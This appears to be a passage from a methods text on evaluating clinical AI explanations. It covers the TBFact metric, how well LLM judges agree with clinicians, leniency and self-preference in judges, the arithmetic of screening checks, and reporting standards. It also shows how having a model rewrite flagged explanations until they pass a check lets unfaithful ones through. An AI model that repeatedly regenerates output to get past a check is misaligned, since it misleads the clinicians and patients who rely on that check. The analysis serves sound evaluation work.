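TBFact is a more recent system for tumor boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists discuss a patient's treatment. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (Yim, Damm and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as a mention, such as a treatment or a test, plus attributes such as its date, body part or negation. A language model labels each part as entailed, contradicted, relevant but unsupported, or otherwise unsupported. A fact earns one point if the other text supports all of it, half a point if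 that text supports the mention but not every attribute, and nothing otherwise. TBFact calculates precision, recall and F1 from these points. Because negation is an attribute, a sentence saying that the cancer has spread could earn half a point even when the reference says it has not.

The table shows how three methods agreed with clinicians' overall ratings. Each value is the average of the Kendall, Pearson and Spearman correlations.

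| Texts | ROUGE | Model judge | TBFact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case descriptions, mixed cancers | 0.21 | 0.28 | **0.34** |
| Case descriptions, breast and lung | 0.06 | 0.04 | **0.07** |
| Case descriptions, chest (at most 999 characters) | 0.24 | **0.32** | 0.10 |
| Case descriptions, skin | 0.25 | **0.30** | 0.29 |
| Recommendations, breast and lung | 0.24 | **0.52** | 0.35 |
| Recommendations, skin | 0.18 | **0.30** | 0.23 |
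| Recommendations, lymphoma and prostate | 0.27 | **0.65** | 0.50 |

TBFact beat ROUGE on six of the seven sets, but it beat the model judge on only two. Its advantage over a judge is that a reviewer can see which facts lost points.

The correlations for breast and lung cancer are near zero partly because 91% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The 13 oncologists also differed in how much detail they wanted. One gave full marks to a summary that lacked many details from the oncologist's own reference. For the mixed cancers, oncologists found fewer than half of the reference's facts in the generated summaries, yet rated those summaries 3.3 to 3.6 on average. Doctors evidently don't weight all facts equally, so a list of required points should mark which ones are essential.

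Yim and colleagues also built a version without references, TBFact-RF, which checks each generated fact against the patient's whole history. On recommendations for skin cancer, its correlation with the overall rating was 0.02. It gave its highest score (0.61) to the model the oncologist had rated lowest, because most of what that model wrote appeared somewhere in the record. This result supports measuring coverage and consistency separately, since a treatment recommendation can consist of true facts about the patient and still be poor advice.

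### Validating a model judge

A language model can also judge an explanation without splitting it into claims. Such judges have done best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians on 93.1% of the answers (Cohen's kappa 0.85). *Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in healthcare, describes a test in which a judge rated summaries of hospital records. Its ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with clinicians' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about 10 minutes.

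A model judge that agrees well with clinicians on one criterion may agree less well on another. For answers to questions about eye disease, *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* reports a kappa between the judge and a senior ophthalmologist of 0.79 for accuracy but only 0.44 for completeness. A second doctor agreed with the ophthalmologist less than the judge did on accuracy (0.66) but more on completeness (0.57). *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges in which even the best matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating each criterion separately.

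Open clinical questions have produced much weaker results. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), leading models and clinical specialists compared the same pairs of answers. The models mostly agreed with the specialists on the best system, but ordered the others differently and reported larger gaps between them. Pooling the models' judgments did not help, as the average correlation with the specialists was still −0.07.

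Overall agreement can make a lenient judge look accurate. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, five judges decided whether answers met 6,853 criteria that physicians had already checked. The physicians had marked 77% as met, so a program that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Some large open models came close to doing this, agreeing with the physicians almost perfectly on criteria that were met but poorly on the rest. GPT-5 was too strict, marking nearly 19 percentage points fewer criteria as met than the physicians did. Evaluators should therefore report agreement separately for sound and faulty texts.

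A model judge may favour text from its own model family (self-preference), a risk that *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) raises. The effect does not always appear, and *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 ranked about equally high whether people or the model judge scored the answers. A similar rank can still hide an inflated score, so it is safer to calculate the gap between judge and clinician ratings for each model, or to use a judge from another developer.

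Model judges can be badly wrong when the texts they are given don't contain the answer. Yim and colleagues had Gemini propose treatment options for patients with various cancers. A GPT judge gave the options 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, while oncologists gave them 2.11, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.05. Assessing such options requires current knowledge of cancer treatment. An evaluator should give the judge the relevant passages and allow it to answer "cannot tell". According to the German study, it is still unclear whether judges reliably use that answer when they should.

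*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* cautions that agreement with experts may vary with the task, model, prompt and criteria. Adding worked examples to the instructions made GPT-4o a worse judge in the test on hospital records. Repeating each judgement shows how much a judge's verdicts vary by chance, and rescoring a fixed set of explanations after every model update shows whether its scoring has shifted.

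A small validation can be informative. For *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatry benchmark, three people labelled 149 responses. The researchers compared candidate judges with the majority label and reported precision and recall for each label. Their judge only extracts features from a response, such as whether it commits to a diagnosis. A fixed rule then turns these features into the label, so a reviewer can trace every decision.

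Comparing a judge with text similarity is a weaker test. In *From Small to Large* (2026), exam answers that the judge accepted contained on average 71% of the correct answer's words, while those it rejected contained 21%. That is reassuring for short answers but would prove little for explanations, since an explanation that reverses the correct meaning also shares most of its words with the correct text. The researchers also compared the judge with a clinician.

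### What a screening check finds and misses

Suppose 5% of 1,000 explanations are unfaithful, and a check flags 80% of the unfaithful ones (its sensitivity) and passes 80% of the faithful ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Faithful | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flags (17%) are right, because faithful explanations far outnumber unfaithful ones and some are flagged by mistake. For half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 96%. If only 1% of the explanations were unfaithful, 8 of the check's 206 flags would be right.

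Real judges show the same pattern. In *AMNESIA* (2026), three judges checked whether disease labels were supported. People also checked about 900 of the labels and rejected about 3%. One judge, MedGemma, flagged 80 labels, 16 of them correctly, and missed 14 unsupported ones. The three judges together flagged 71, 17 of them correctly, and missed 12.

Combining two checks can reduce either missed errors or false alarms, but it increases the other. If 50 of 1,000 explanations are unfaithful, and both checks have 80% sensitivity and specificity and make independent mistakes, flagging every explanation that either check rejects would miss only 2 unfaithful ones but raise 390 flags. Flagging only those that both reject would cut the flags to 70 but miss 18. Two language models tend to make similar mistakes, so adding a second one usually helps less than in this example.

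As a way to save clinicians' time, the single check works fairly well. They read 230 explanations instead of 1,000 and find four-fifths of the errors. A random sample of the passed explanations then completes the estimate:

estimated errors = confirmed errors among the flagged + passed explanations × share of errors in the sample

If clinicians read 100 of the 770 and find one error, the estimate is 40 + 770 × 0.01, or about 48 errors. The sample is small for such a rare event, and there is about a 25% chance that it contains none of the 10 missed errors. Even if clinicians find no errors in the sample, the true rate among passed explanations could be around 3%.

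Sending explanations to patients without a clinician's review is much harder to justify. Releasing every explanation that passes would send out 10 unfaithful ones for every 760 faithful ones, and withholding every flagged one would deprive 190 patients of a faithful explanation. Whether a 1.3% error rate is acceptable depends on the kind of error, because a mistaken instruction to restart metformin could put someone in hospital, while a wrong appointment time is only a nuisance.

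Having the model rewrite flagged explanations until they pass works worst where errors are most likely. If the model's explanations of a difficult case are unfaithful half the time, and the check passes 20% of unfaithful explanations and 80% of faithful ones, each attempt has a 10% chance of being unfaithful and passing and a 40% chance of being faithful and passing. One in five of the explanations that finally pass would be unfaithful. A case that fails its first check should therefore go to a clinician.

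### What to publish

Another team should be able to repeat the evaluation and see where it might be wrong. The report needs:

- the claim, the pass criteria and the date when the evaluators fixed them;
- the number and origin of the cases, and how the evaluators chose them;
- the models that wrote the explanations, with versions and full prompts;
- the source given to each check, and the number and authors of the references;
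- the software version and settings of every metric, including tokenization, stemming, language model, layer, weighting and rescaling;
- the direction of each comparison, and whether the score is precision, recall or F1;
- the token limits, and how many texts exceeded them;
- the sentence scores, or at least the minimum and the number below the cut-off, with the cases used to set that cut-off;
- the instructions, evidence, version and temperature of each model judge, and the number of runs;
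- the number of flags, how many were right, and the errors in the random sample, by type and severity;
- the clinicians' qualifications, what they could see, and how often they agreed;
- 95% intervals for error rates, correlations and differences between models.

Reports should also include cases where a judge failed to return a valid score. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight judges and allowed each up to two retries after an invalid score. It replaced any score still missing with the value farthest from the physician's. Leaving those cases out would have made an unreliable judge look better than it was.
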